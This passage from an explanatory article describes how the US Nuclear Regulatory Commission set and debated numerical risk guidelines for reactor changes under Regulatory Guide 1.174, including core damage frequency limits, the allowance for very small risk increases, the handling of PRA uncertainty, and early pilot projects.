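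The staff did not dispute the arithmetic, but they recommended keeping the 10⁻⁴ limit. In his 1997 paper, Callan defended it as a statement of the NRC's interest in preventing core damage and in balancing prevention with mitigation. The staff already used the figure to decide whether new requirements were worth imposing and to review advanced reactor designs. They did agree to let plants above the limit make very small increases in risk.

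This answers the first complaint, because a limit on core damage does not have to follow from a limit on deaths. It answers the third less well, because an owner who suspects that a full PRA would show a total above 10⁻⁴ still has a reason not to commission one, unless a planned change is large enough to require it.

Evidence supported the second complaint. George Apostolakis, the committee's vice chairman, told the December 2000 meeting that at least 19 pressurized water reactors, the most common type in the United States, had a CDF above 10⁻⁴ according to their owners' figures. The reactors were still running, and some owners planned to extend their licences.

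### Proposals for firm limits

In August 1996 the advisory committee recommended raising the 10⁻⁴ figure for core damage from a subsidiary benchmark to a fundamental safety goal, alongside the health objectives. According to Callan's 1998 paper, the staff thought this would make clear to the public that the NRC wanted to prevent core damage even when it harmed nobody, and would open the number to wider comment than it had received in 1990. But they also thought that plants that met the health objectives might fail the new goal, and that a goal for core damage without one for releases could suggest that the NRC cared less about containment.

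In May 1998 the committee asked whether there should be a firm limit above each goal, which would create three zones. A plant above the limit would need immediate action. Between the limit and the goal, the NRC would look for improvements that were worth their cost. Below the goal, it would require nothing more. The committee's trial goals of 1980 had also paired limits with goals.

Travers replied for the staff that the NRC already had such a structure in its backfit rule, which governs when the agency may order changes at an existing plant. The agency must order any change needed for adequate protection. It may order other changes only if they improve safety substantially and justify their cost, or if the plant is violating its existing requirements. But adequate protection has no numerical definition, and the committee wanted to give it one.

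At the December 2000 meeting, Kress described a hypothetical plant that follows every regulation and passes every inspection but has a CDF of 5×10⁻³. He argued that so high a figure should count when the NRC judges adequate protection. Murphy described another hypothetical plant, with a CDF of 10⁻⁶ and a LERF of 10⁻⁷, both beyond doubt, whose owner expels the NRC's resident inspectors. Despite these low figures, the NRC would immediately lose its assurance of adequate protection and could order the owner to readmit the inspectors or shut down.

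Murphy's example shows that a low CDF is not enough to establish adequate protection, but a very high CDF should still be enough to rule it out, as Kress's example suggests. Murphy agreed that a number would eventually become part of the definition of adequate protection, but thought the NRC needed more experience with PRA first.

The commissioners had already decided in June 2000 to keep 10⁻⁴ as a subsidiary objective, add a LERF of 10⁻⁵ with the same status, and drop the 10⁻⁶ guideline. They refused to adopt even a qualitative goal of preventing severe core damage. They also told the staff to state that the safety goals are goals and not limits. Murphy said that plants do not have to meet the goals, and that the NRC uses them to decide when to stop adding requirements. Committee member Graham Wallis found this strange, because in a game the point is "to score a goal, not to stop at the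 goal line". The chairman, Dana Powers, answered that a regulator with no stopping point would keep demanding improvements at tremendous cost.

The commissioners were still resisting firm limits in March 2024, when they considered a draft licensing rule for new reactors. The staff wanted to require applicants to show that they met the health objectives. According to White, all four commissioners opposed writing the objectives into the rule, mostly because they thought doing so would be too inflexible. Instead, they told the staff to have each applicant propose its own measure of the plant's overall risk.

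### Sites with several reactors

Both limits apply to each reactor separately, but a person who lives beside several reactors is exposed to all of them. One reactor exactly at the LERF limit gives someone within a mile a yearly risk of early death of 3×10⁻⁷, so two give 6×10⁻⁷, which exceeds the allowance of 5×10⁻⁷. For the cancer objective, four reactors with a CDF of 10⁻⁴ would add up to 1.6×10⁻⁶, just inside the allowance of 1.9×10⁻⁶, and a fifth would exceed it. Most reactors are well below the limits, so few sites should come close to these totals, but keeping each reactor within the limits does not guarantee that the site meets the health objectives.

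Adding up the risks from each reactor can also understate the danger, because it treats each accident as a separate event. At Fukushima Dai-ichi in 2011, one earthquake and tsunami led to core damage in three reactors. Such an accident can release more radioactivity than an accident at a single reactor, and the same crews and equipment have to deal with all the damaged reactors. The chance of death given an accident could then be higher than the values used to derive the limits.

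The simplest remedy would be to set one limit for the whole site and divide it among the reactors. With four reactors, each would get a LERF limit of 2.5×10⁻⁶. A safe reactor would then face a stricter limit just because it shared a site, and the limits would still not account for accidents that affect several reactors at once. A regulator could instead compare the risk from the entire site directly with the health objectives, but this would require a Level 3 PRA that models all the reactors together. Kim and Kim wrote in 2018 that discussion of safety goals for whole sites was only gradually emerging. They did not propose such a goal, and their check of the limits considers one reactor at a time.

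## Why may a plant above the limits still add a little risk?

The draft of Regulatory Guide 1.174 that the NRC published in June 1997 did not normally allow a plant above either limit on total risk to add any risk. The staff later proposed an exception for very small increases, partly because a PRA cannot distinguish a very small increase from none. The commissioners who head the NRC approved the exception in March 1998.

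### No increase, or a small one?

NRC staff raised the question of added risk in SECY-96-218, a paper they sent to the commissioners in October 1996. The NRC could require a licensee that used a PRA to support a change to show that the change was risk-neutral, meaning the plant's risk would not rise. Or it could accept a small rise in some circumstances and define both "small" and the circumstances in its guidance.

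The staff preferred to allow small increases in risk. At a public meeting that month, transcribed in NRC's *Briefing on PRA Implementation Plan* (1996), Gary Holahan of the staff said the agency already did so. Some of the ordinary licence amendments it approved made a plant slightly riskier, but nobody calculated by how much. Under the new policy, the NRC would make such decisions "consciously, knowingly, and with some numerical analysis". Because the earlier increases went uncalculated, a risk-neutral rule would have been harder on a licensee that calculated a small increase than on one that calculated nothing.

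Greta Dicus, one of the commissioners, asked what would happen if a plant got one small increase after another. Holahan answered that the licensee would update its PRA between changes, so everyone could see how close the plant had come to a limit. His colleague Thomas King also mentioned the idea of applying the backfit rule in reverse, by asking whether a licensee's savings were worth the added risk. King said the staff had discussed this but had no answer yet.

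The commissioners replied in January 1997 in a memorandum from their secretary, *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1997). They accepted small increases in risk under certain conditions, but told the staff to define "small" and "under certain conditions" more precisely, give a sound rationale for the definitions and monitor the cumulative change in risk at each plant. They also tentatively agreed that the staff could apply the safety goals to individual plants, which they had ruled out in 1990 and again in 1995, but they wanted a legal analysis first. One problem for the lawyers was that a licensee's later, improved PRA might make a change that the NRC had already approved look unacceptable.

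### The draft guide of June 1997

The staff first defined "small" in the draft, DG-1061. The table compares how the draft and the guide the NRC issued in 1998 treat core damage frequency (CDF).

| Increase in CDF per reactor-year | Plant below 10⁻⁴, draft and final guide | Plant above 10⁻⁴, draft | Plant above 10⁻⁴, final guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a decrease | Considered | Considered | Considered |
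| Below 10⁻⁶ | Considered | Not normally considered | Considered |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considered, with closer review | Not normally considered | Not considered |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Not normally considered | Not normally considered | Not normally considered |

The draft applied the same approach to large early release frequency (LERF), with limits ten times lower. As in the current guide, the NRC let licensees argue that a change that exceeded a guideline had benefits the PRA did not include.

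The rule created a sharp cutoff at a CDF of 10⁻⁴. The owner of a plant with a CDF of 9.9×10⁻⁵ could ask to add 9×10⁻⁷, while the owner of one with a CDF of 1.01×10⁻⁴ could normally add nothing, even though the difference between the two plants is too small for any PRA to measure reliably.

The staff also meant to stop a plant from exceeding the guideline for total risk. In September 1997, *Acceptance Guidelines and Consensus Standards for Use in Risk-Informed Regulation* (Callan, 1997) described the draft as limiting any increase to the plant's available margin below the guideline. On that description, the limit applied to total risk after the change. The current guide leaves unclear whether it still does.

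### What industry and the pilot projects showed

The staff held a three-day workshop on the draft in August 1997 and received about 40 sets of written comments. The staff was also testing the approach at several plants. *Quarterly Status for the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Implementation Plan* (Callan, 1997) lists the treatment of very small increases in risk among the main issues at the workshop.

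Industry had complained that the limit on total CDF was stricter than the health objectives, would shut out many plants and would discourage full PRAs. These complaints were stronger under a risk-neutral rule, which allowed plants above the limit no increase in risk. Suppose a licensee's PRA covered only equipment failures at full power and gave a CDF of 7×10⁻⁵. If the licensee extended it to fires, earthquakes and shutdown periods and found another 4×10⁻⁵, the total would be 1.1×10⁻⁴, which is above the limit. The plant would be no more dangerous than before, but under the draft its owner could no longer have made even a trivial increase in risk.

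Comanche Peak in Texas, one of the test plants, came close to the limit on total risk. Its owner wanted to use risk estimates to schedule tests of pumps and valves. Callan reported that the plant's CDF would approach 10⁻⁴ once the analysis covered external events and shutdown, so the staff gave the request a closer technical and management review. If the total had been slightly higher, the owner would have had to show that the new schedule added no risk.

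The staff's own main concern was wasted effort. In SECY-97-287, his December 1997 paper on the final guidance, Callan wrote that the draft would lead licensees and reviewers to spend significant resources on changes in risk too small to estimate meaningfully. Risk-informed regulation was supposed to direct their attention to what mattered most for safety. In September, he had argued that treating very small changes as important would contradict the definition of the term.

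### The case for 10⁻⁶

In December, Callan gave the commissioners two options. They could keep the risk-neutral rule, or they could let any plant add a very small amount of risk without a detailed assessment of its total risk. He recommended the second, with "very small" meaning an increase of less than 10⁻⁶ in CDF and less than 10⁻⁷ in LERF.

Each figure is one percent of the corresponding limit on total risk. That ratio alone does not justify the figures, since the staff could have picked half a percent or two percent. If each of 100 reactors added 10⁻⁶ per year to its CDF, the fleet would average one more core damage accident every 10,000 years.

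Callan also cited the margin between calculated accident frequencies and the health objectives. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1996) discussed a calculation according to which those objectives alone would allow a CDF of about 10⁻³. An increase of 10⁻⁶ is a thousandth of that.

Another reason was consistency with the NRC's Regulatory Analysis Guidelines, which the staff use to decide whether a safety improvement is worth ordering. The guidelines include screening criteria for how much an improvement must change CDF and containment performance before the staff will consider it. If the NRC would not order one licensee to install something because it would reduce CDF too little, it would be inconsistent to make another licensee keep a measure that does equally little.

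The comparison is reasonable for a single decision but not for a series of them. When the NRC declines to order an improvement, the plant's risk stays the same, but each increase it approves raises the risk, and the licensee can then request another. Callan had acknowledged part of this difference in April, in *Draft Regulatory Guides, Standard Review Plans and NUREG Document* (Callan, 1997). He wrote that the commissioners had approved the safety goals in 1990 for deciding how far to improve plants, and that using them to judge increases in risk was new.

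His last reason was that 10⁻⁶ is about the limit of what a PRA can resolve. Minor changes in how an analyst runs the calculation can move the result by more than that. Because of this imprecision, neither licensees nor staff could rule out that many apparently neutral changes were extremely small increases in risk, so he thought the risk-neutral rule was impractical.

Callan conceded that his proposal would let plants already above the limits move further above them, though only in very small steps. To limit this, he wanted licensees to track the cumulative effect of their changes. If there were signs that a plant was above a limit, the staff would also ask the licensee to explain in writing why it could not practically make the change in a way that lowered risk, if necessary by combining it with other changes. The current guide is milder, because it calls for a focus on lowering risk only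 if the total may be "considerably" above the limit.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had reviewed a draft of the proposal. In its letter *Proposed Final Regulatory Guide 1.174 and Standard Review Plan Chapter 19* (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1997), dated the day before Callan's paper, the committee called the exception for very small increases appropriate and recommended that the NRC issue the guide.

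### The upper boundary at 10⁻⁵

The staff gave less explanation for the largest increase they would normally consider, 10⁻⁵ for CDF and 10⁻⁶ for LERF. In April, Callan explained that the staff wanted risk to rise only in small steps, so that there would be time to monitor each change and correct any problem before the next. He also thought it prudent to keep increases small until the NRC had gained experience with the method. The same figures appear in the 2018 revision, although his second reason makes them sound provisional.

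In September he added that the staff considered these increases small compared with the health objectives and the limits on total risk. The calculations behind the total limits support this. An extra 10⁻⁶ of LERF would use 6 percent of the early-death allowance, and an extra 10⁻⁵ of CDF would use about 2 percent of the cancer allowance.

The increase is larger relative to a plant's total CDF. It is a tenth of the limit on total CDF, and it would raise the frequency of core damage by a fifth at a plant with a CDF of 5×10⁻⁵, about the median that Siu and colleagues found.

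Callan wrote that the upper figures, too, were consistent with the Regulatory Analysis Guidelines, but he did not set out the comparison. According to his October report, the staff planned to examine plants where a single type of accident sequence had a frequency above 10⁻⁵, looking for features that might justify ordering improvements. The NRC therefore already began to consider requiring improvements at 10⁻⁵, which may be why it would not normally let a licensee add that much risk with one amendment.

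### The decision of March 1998

The commissioners approved the exception on 19 March 1998. Their memorandum, *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1998), allows very small increases in risk whatever the plant's calculated total, provided that licensees track the cumulative effect of their changes and NRC staff monitor it. The commissioners told the staff to treat 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ as guidelines rather than hard cut-offs. They also warned against thinking only about when to allow increases. If a PRA revealed significant vulnerabilities at a plant, the right goal for both the licensee and the NRC might be to reduce its risk.

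The conditions were slightly weaker than those the staff had proposed. Callan had recommended that the NRC also set an acceptance guideline for the cumulative increase. The commissioners required tracking and monitoring but no cumulative limit.

All four commissioners voted for the exception, according to NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1998), and for the staff's approach to uncertainty, which included comparing mean estimates with the limits. They disagreed about two proposals for further work:

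- The staff wanted to consider extra guidelines for accidents during shutdown. Nils Diaz and Edward McGaffigan opposed this, and the Commission did not approve it.
- The staff also wanted to study separate limits for temporary conditions, such as a period when equipment is out of service and the CDF is well above its yearly average. Only Diaz opposed this, and the Commission approved it.

### Too small to matter, or only unmeasured?

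Callan gave two examples of minor choices that can move a PRA's result by more than 10⁻⁶. One is the truncation limit, the frequency below which the software drops accident sequences to keep the model manageable. If it dropped 20,000 sequences, each just under 10⁻¹⁰, the calculated CDF would be almost 2×10⁻⁶ too low. The other is the recovery factor, which accounts for the chance that the crew will restore failed equipment in time. If an analyst decided that the crew would succeed half the time in a sequence with a frequency of 5×10⁻⁶, the calculated CDF would fall by 2.5×10⁻⁶.

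The model's limited resolution is a strong argument against a risk-neutral rule, because a regulator cannot enforce a limit of zero with a model that cannot distinguish zero from 10⁻⁶, but it is a poor argument that small increases are harmless. The comparisons with the total limit and with the cost-benefit guidelines show that a true increase of 5×10⁻⁷ hardly matters. But if the model cannot resolve differences of that size, a calculated increase of 5×10⁻⁷ might be a true increase of 3×10⁻⁶, which belongs in the next band. If taken literally, the resolution argument also undermines the new boundary of 10⁻⁶, since the model could not reliably sort requests into those above and below it.

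The problem is often less severe because many of the model's errors affect the figures before and after the change equally, so they cancel out in the difference. A ΔCDF of 3×10⁻⁷ can therefore be meaningful even if the total CDF is uncertain by far more.

The errors do not cancel when the flaw is in the part of the model that the change affects. Suppose a licensee wants to test a valve less often, and every sequence in which that valve fails has a frequency below the truncation limit. The software drops these sequences from both calculations, so the calculated ΔCDF is zero whatever the change's real effect. The same happens with causes of accidents that the PRA leaves out. In the 1997 draft, the NRC described such contributions as difficult or impossible to estimate, and gave the influence of a plant's organisation as an example.

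A licensee can sometimes check whether a small calculated increase in risk is really small or just uncertain. It could lower the truncation limit and assume that the valve never works. If CDF still rises by only 4×10⁻⁷, less frequent testing cannot add more than that, at least in the accidents the PRA covers, and the increase is too small to matter. The licensee could also repeat the calculation with other plausible assumptions, as Callan recommended even for very small increases. If the results range from 2×10⁻⁷ to 8×10⁻⁶, the licensee doesn't know how large the increase is, and a central estimate below 10⁻⁶ is a weak reason to treat it as very small.

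Risk increases that the PRA misses may also add up, because many requests relax a requirement, and the missed effects of doing so are more likely to raise risk than to lower it. The licensee would have to find these increases by monitoring how the equipment performs after the change, which may take many years for rare accidents.

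## How does a licensee show that a change meets the guidelines?

The NRC divides a licensee's work on a request into four elements: define the change, analyse it, plan how to introduce and monitor it, and submit the request. Licensees often return to an earlier element. For instance, they may redefine the change if the analysis gives a poor result.

### Defining the change

The licensee identifies the parts of the licensing basis that the change would affect, and the equipment, procedures and activities involved. It should also consider why each requirement exists. It then gathers the relevant engineering studies, operating experience and PRA results, and checks whether its PRA can represent the change.

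The NRC expects the licensee to look for requirements that are too weak as well as ones that are too strict. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave an example in early 1999. Its *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach* describes a plant where NRC regulations covered about 635 valves and 33 pumps. The owner found that about 515 of the valves and 12 of the pumps posed little risk. It also found 25 components that posed a high risk, although the existing rules treated them like any others.

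### What the NRC requires of a PRA

The analysis usually depends on a PRA, and the NRC judges whether that PRA is acceptable for the request in four respects:

- its scope, meaning the hazards and operating states it covers
- its level of detail, which must be enough to represent the change
- its technical soundness
- its match to the plant as built and operated

The NRC demands more of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) when the decision relies on it more heavily. A licensee can use a simpler PRA if the increase in risk is very small or if the justification relies mostly on traditional engineering.

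When the NRC first issued Regulatory Guide 1.174, neither it nor the industry had a standard for the quality, scope or adequacy of PRAs, as GAO told Congress in early 1999. GAO also reported that NRC inspections of 26 plants had found some owners without accurate design documents. A PRA based on outdated drawings does not represent the current plant.

The missing standard arrived over the next few years. According to the NRC, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, submitted a peer review programme in April 2000. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a PRA standard in April 2002, which covered accidents that start inside the plant at full power but left out fires. The NRC published draft guidance on PRA adequacy in November 2002 and then prepared it for trial use, according to its staff memorandum *ACRS Review of Regulatory Guide*. The guidance became Regulatory Guide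 1.200.

The third revision, NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), endorses a broader standard from 2009, with some exceptions. The standard covers hazards inside and outside the plant, including earthquakes, while the reactor is producing power. Qualified peer reviewers check the PRA against the standard and record its strengths and weaknesses. NRC staff can then focus on the PRA's key assumptions and the problems the reviewers found, instead of reviewing the whole model in depth. The licensee must tell the NRC how it has dealt with any findings that remain open.

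A PRA can meet the standard and still lack the detail a particular request needs. The reactor manufacturer Westinghouse raised this in its 2017 comments on the draft of the current Regulatory Guide 1.174, noting that some requests need a more detailed model of particular systems than others do. NRC made a small change in response, according to its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285*. The draft had described peer review as important in ensuring that a PRA is acceptable, and the final version calls it only "an important consideration".

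### Three kinds of uncertainty

Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in the model, such as how often a pump fails. The analyst gives each number a probability distribution instead of a single value. A computer then repeatedly draws a value from each distribution and recalculates the CDF, which produces a distribution for the CDF. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote in a 1997 letter to the NRC's chairman, *Treatment of Uncertainties Versus Point Values in the PRA-Related Decisionmaking Process*, that analysts had "no excuse" for omitting this step.

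When one uncertain number appears twice in a risk calculation, the computer must use the same drawn value in both places. Suppose an accident requires two identical pumps to fail, and the analyst thinks each pump's failure probability is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.018. Whichever value is right applies to both pumps, so the probability that both fail is the average of the two squared values, 1.64×10⁻⁴. This is 64 percent higher than the 1×10⁻⁴ obtained by squaring the average value, 0.01.

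Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how to represent something, such as how well operators perform or how a coolant pump's seals behave when they lose cooling. For earthquakes, analysts often weight several rival models and combine them. More commonly, they choose one model, and the licensee tests whether a reasonable alternative would change the decision. The NRC wants the licensee to examine only those alternatives that would push the result towards rejection and that have at least as sound a technical basis as the assumption in the PRA. Under these alternatives, the change should generally stay in the same region of the charts.

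Completeness uncertainty comes from what the PRA leaves out. Sometimes a method exists but the licensee has not applied it, as often happens with external hazards and shutdown periods. The licensee can then extend the PRA, calculate an upper bound or show that the missing part does not affect the decision. It can also design the change so that it does not affect the accidents the PRA omits. For other omissions, no accepted method exists, and the NRC has to rely on defense in depth, safety margins and monitoring.

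### Why the NRC compares mean values

The guidelines are single numbers, but a PRA that accounts for parameter uncertainty gives a distribution. For example, an invented plant has a median CDF of 3×10⁻⁵ and a 5 percent chance that the CDF is above 3×10⁻⁴. If the distribution is lognormal, a form analysts often use that has a long upper tail, the mean is about 8×10⁻⁵. In December 1997, Callan compared three ways to judge such a result.

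| Rule | Result for the invented plant |
|---|---|
| The mean must be below 10⁻⁴ | Passes, at 8×10⁻⁵ |
| The NRC must have a chosen degree of confidence that the CDF is below 10⁻⁴ | Confidence is about 80 percent, so the plant fails if the NRC requires 95 percent |
| The mean must be below 10⁻⁴ and the 95th percentile below a second, higher limit | Passes only if the second limit is above 3×10⁻⁴ |

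Callan thought no option was clearly best in theory. He recommended the mean chiefly because the NRC had designed the safety goals for comparison with mean values. A confidence rule with the same limit would have been much stricter. To reach 95 percent confidence with a distribution of the same shape, the invented plant would have to cut its mean CDF by two thirds, to about 2.7×10⁻⁵. Callan also warned that a high percentile could give false assurance, because the shape of a distribution's tails is partly arbitrary. The rule with two limits would have required the commissioners to choose a second limit.

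The mean is stricter than the median and in typical PRAs lies at about the 70th to 80th percentile. It is also more practical, because analysts can add the means for fires, floods and earthquakes to get the mean of the total, which they can't do with percentiles.

But the mean also depends on the tails, as Callan acknowledged. If the analyst kept the invented plant's median but put the 95th percentile at 15 times the median instead of 10, the mean would rise to about 1.2×10⁻⁴ and the plant would not meet the guidelines.

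The staff also considered putting every source of uncertainty into one distribution. Callan rejected this because it would take a lot of work, would hide the analyst's judgments in the result and still could not include accidents that nobody had analysed. He preferred to calculate the mean from the uncertainties that analysts can quantify, then test the other assumptions separately. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported this approach. It wrote that single values should not be the only basis for a decision, and that the NRC should also discuss the accident scenarios that contribute most to the risk.

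### A plant with no earthquake model

Suppose a plant's PRA covers only internal events and gives a mean base CDF of 6×10⁻⁵. The licensee proposes a change with a ΔCDF of 3×10⁻⁶. That increase is in Region II, so the licensee must show that the total CDF is below 10⁻⁴. For simplicity, assume that earthquakes are the only important hazard missing from the PRA.

The PRA does not show how much risk earthquakes contribute. If they contribute 1×10⁻⁵, the total is 7×10⁻⁵ and the request can go ahead. If they contribute 5×10⁻⁵, the total is 1.1×10⁻⁴ and the NRC will not consider the request.

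The licensee could start with an upper bound. Suppose earthquakes strong enough to threaten the core occur at the site once in 50,000 years, and the licensee assumes that every one of them causes core damage. Their contribution is then at most 2×10⁻⁵ per year, the total is at most 8×10⁻⁵, and the licensee may not need a detailed model. If the bound were 6×10⁻⁵ instead, earthquakes could change the decision. Under a policy the commissioners set in 2004, the licensee should then use a PRA that meets the endorsed standard for that hazard.

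Kee and Johnson (2016), in *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications*, put the five-year cost of an earthquake PRA at $2.3 million to $5.2 million. They estimate that a site with two reactors already spends about $1 million a year maintaining its PRA. A licensee that expects a change to save less than such a model costs may shrink the change until it fits in Region III, or drop it.

In Region III, the same gap matters much less. Suppose the licensee reduces the change so that it raises the chance of all the emergency generators failing by only 8×10⁻⁵. The plant loses grid power once in 20 years, and the crew fails to restore cooling in one case out of ten, so the ΔCDF from internal events is:

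5×10⁻² × 8×10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 4×10⁻⁷

The licensee no longer has to establish whether the plant's total is 7×10⁻⁵ or 1.1×10⁻⁴. It only has to show that earthquakes would not add much to the increase. If an earthquake cuts off grid power once in 1,000 years, and the crew then never restores cooling, the extra ΔCDF is:

10⁻³ × 8×10⁻⁵ × 1 = 8×10⁻⁸

The sum is 4.8×10⁻⁷, still well inside Region III. An earthquake that wrecks the generators contributes to the plant's base CDF but not to ΔCDF, because the generators would fail with or without the change. The licensee can therefore show that the increase is very small without knowing how often earthquakes damage the core. If there were signs that total CDF was considerably above 10⁻⁴, the licensee might still have to justify not reducing it.

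### Defense in depth and safety margins

The analysis must also show that the change respects defense in depth. The NRC counts four layers of protection: a robust plant in which few accidents start, systems that prevent core damage, a containment that holds the radioactivity, and emergency measures such as evacuation. The licensee has to address seven considerations:

1. There is still a reasonable balance among the four layers.
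2. The plant does not rely too much on programmes, such as inspections and procedures, to make up for weaker equipment.
3. Safety systems keep enough duplication, independence and variety for the demands they may face.
4. The plant keeps its defenses against common-cause failures.
5. Several barriers still separate the radioactive material from the environment.
6. The plant keeps its defenses against human error.
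7. The plant still meets the intent of its design criteria.

If a change has no effect on one of these considerations, the licensee must say so and briefly explain why. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked in 2017 whether small effects on several considerations could add up to a failure, and the NRC answered that they could. The institute also wanted to delete the seventh consideration, arguing that the regulations already include the design criteria and that nobody had defined their intent. The NRC kept it so that licensees would think about the purpose of the criteria as well as compliance. The institute's objection has some force, since the NRC writes that compliance with the regulations may fully address this consideration.

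A change can pass both charts and still fail here. Suppose different crews service a plant's two emergency generators in different weeks, and the owner wants one crew to service both on the same day. The PRA uses an industry-average figure for common-cause failures, which does not depend on the maintenance schedule, so the calculated ΔCDF is close to zero. But a crew that fits the wrong part to one generator may now fit it to both. The change removes a defense against common-cause failure, and the NRC could refuse it unless the owner added another, such as an independent check.

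A change can also fall within the charts' limits despite a much larger loss of protection. If a very safe plant has a CDF of 8×10⁻⁷, its LERF cannot exceed that figure. Even if the owner let the containment become useless, ΔLERF would be at most 8×10⁻⁷, which is in Region II, and total LERF would be far below 10⁻⁵. The change would still fail because it would eliminate one layer of protection.

To show that a change keeps enough safety margin, the licensee must show that the plant will still meet the applicable engineering codes and standards, or alternatives that the NRC has approved. The plant must also meet the acceptance criteria in its safety analysis, such as a maximum pressure or temperature in an accident. If the licensee wants to revise those criteria, it must leave enough margin for errors in the analysis and data.

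When a result is close to a guideline, NRC managers also consider factors that a PRA handles poorly. The licensee should discuss whether the change makes the plant more complicated to run, adds to the staff's workload or affects general safety practices. Managers also look at inspection findings, recent operating problems and the plant's location. The same calculated increase in risk might therefore be acceptable at a well-run plant but not at one with a poor inspection record.

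### Introducing and monitoring the change

The third element is a plan for introducing the change and checking the analysis against experience. The NRC expects a licensee to proceed in stages if the results are uncertain or the change affects equipment across the plant. Its main concern is that looser requirements for a large class of components, such as valves, could let many of them deteriorate unexpectedly and fail at once. A licensee with a weak analysis can also limit the change, for example by relaxing requirements only for components with compelling evidence of low importance.

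After the change, the licensee tracks whether the equipment performs as the analysis assumed. It must find the cause of significant failures, correct them and consider whether similar components elsewhere have the same problem. If the monitoring already required by the Maintenance Rule, a separate regulation, covers this equipment, the licensee can use that. The licensee keeps the results on site for NRC inspectors but doesn't have to report them.

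Monitoring is slow to reveal a higher failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose the failure rate used in the PRA is one in 50 starts for a generator, and the crew makes 24 test starts a year. In five years, the crew should see two or three failures. If the rate had doubled, it should see about five, but there is about a one in ten chance of seeing five or more even at the original rate. The NRC wants licensees to coordinate their monitoring with industry-wide programmes, which would give them more data, though data from other plants may not reveal a problem specific to one site.

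### Submitting the request

The application must describe the change, its effect on the licensing basis and the reasons for it. The licensee also submits its evaluation of defense in depth and safety margins. For the PRA, the NRC expects:

- ΔCDF and ΔLERF, with the accidents that contribute most to each
- the effect on important accident sequences, such as those that contribute more than 5 percent of the risk
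- the operator actions that affect the result, with the error probabilities the analyst used
- the key assumptions, and results under other plausible assumptions
- information about base CDF and LERF, in more depth for Region II than for Region III
- evidence that the PRA is acceptable, including the peer review

The licensee should also identify equipment that needs stricter requirements and report earlier changes that its PRA does not yet include. NRC staff then judge the whole application independently.

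### The criticism that PRAs are incomplete

This work produces a detailed estimate, but the estimate leaves out some causes of accidents, notably poor management. Poor management can lead to rushed maintenance, weak training and ignored warnings throughout a plant, making many failures more likely at the same time. If core damage requires three failures and poor management doubles the probability of each, the chance that all three happen rises eightfold.

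The NRC has known about this gap for decades. In a March 1998 memorandum signed by Hoyle, the commissioners noted that they had approved money to develop better methods and data on the reliability of organisations. Twenty years later, the NRC wrote that analysts still could not explicitly assess how organisational performance affects a plant's risk. Kee and Johnson quote a similar warning from Doorn and Hansson (2011) that PRA may encourage a "one-sided focus on those dangers that can be assigned meaningful probabilities".

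One reply is that traditional rules do not measure management either. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards argued that the NRC should ask whether using a PRA improves on the existing system, not whether the PRA is good enough in absolute terms. This is a good defense of using PRA to find weaknesses, but a weaker defense of using it to relax requirements. An old requirement may protect the plant against causes that the PRA leaves out, and the PRA would then understate the requirement's benefit. The committee accepted part of this objection, writing that large unquantified uncertainties, where relevant, weaken a PRA-based argument for relaxing a requirement.

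Another reply is that PRAs also overestimate some risks. Kee and Johnson report an industry consensus that the fire models that plants built under NRC guidance substantially overestimate fire risk. According to the advisory committee, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study was too pessimistic about containments and too optimistic about earthquakes and fires. A total can therefore be wrong in either direction, but these examples don't show that the errors cancel, and overestimating fire risk doesn't protect a plant against bad management.

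### Calculated frequencies and the accident record

Critics also point to the accident record. Siu and colleagues made a simple count based on the one American core damage accident and got a rate about six times the median CDF of 5×10⁻⁵ in the PRAs they collected.

The gap could be due to chance. If every reactor had had a CDF of 5×10⁻⁵ over the 3,840 reactor-years in the count, the chance of at least one accident would have been about 17 percent. At 10⁻⁴, roughly the fleet average in the mid-1990s, it would have been about 32 percent.

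The NRC would need about 30,000 reactor-years without a core damage accident to be 95 percent confident, from the operating record alone, that the average CDF is below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. A fleet of 100 reactors would take 300 years to accumulate that much experience, and its plants and operators would change many times during that period.

Fukushima is a stronger objection to incomplete PRAs than any simple count. A PRA limited to internal events would have left out the earthquake and tsunami that caused the accident, even if it modelled the pumps and valves accurately. Better methods can fill that kind of gap, since analysts know how to model earthquakes and floods. But analysts have no accepted model of how management affects risk, and there have been too few accidents to estimate its influence from the record.

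## What changes have been approved with it, and with what numbers?

Licensees have used Regulatory Guide 1.174 to seek less frequent equipment tests, more time for repairs, exemptions from engineering rules and new fire protection programmes. The NRC has written companion guides for several of these uses. Regulatory Guide 1.175 covers tests of pumps and valves, 1.177 technical specifications, 1.178 pipe inspections, 1.201 sorting equipment by its importance to safety, and 1.205 fire protection.

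### The pilot projects of the 1990s

The NRC tried out the approach at several plants while drafting the guide. At Comanche Peak, NRC staff and contractors spent a week in July 1997 examining the PRA behind the proposed schedule of pump and valve tests. NRC (1997) reported that the model left out some ways of preventing core damage, used optimistic estimates of how often crews would repair failed equipment, and did not yet include the plant's own performance data. Leaving out ways of preventing core damage makes the calculated risk too high, while optimistic repair estimates make it too low. Because the plant's CDF was so close to 10⁻⁴, errors in either direction could have mattered, but the reviewers thought the owner could fix them.

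The owner of the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, wanted to grade its quality assurance, the checks and records that show equipment is fit for use. It would keep strict controls on equipment that mattered to risk and relax them for the rest. NRC staff finished their safety evaluation in October 1997. GAO later told Congress that the NRC had approved a pilot project at South Texas, but that the owner could not carry it out because it conflicted with other NRC regulations. A later regulation, 10 CFR 50.69, allows licensees to sort equipment by risk and adjust the special requirements that apply to it.

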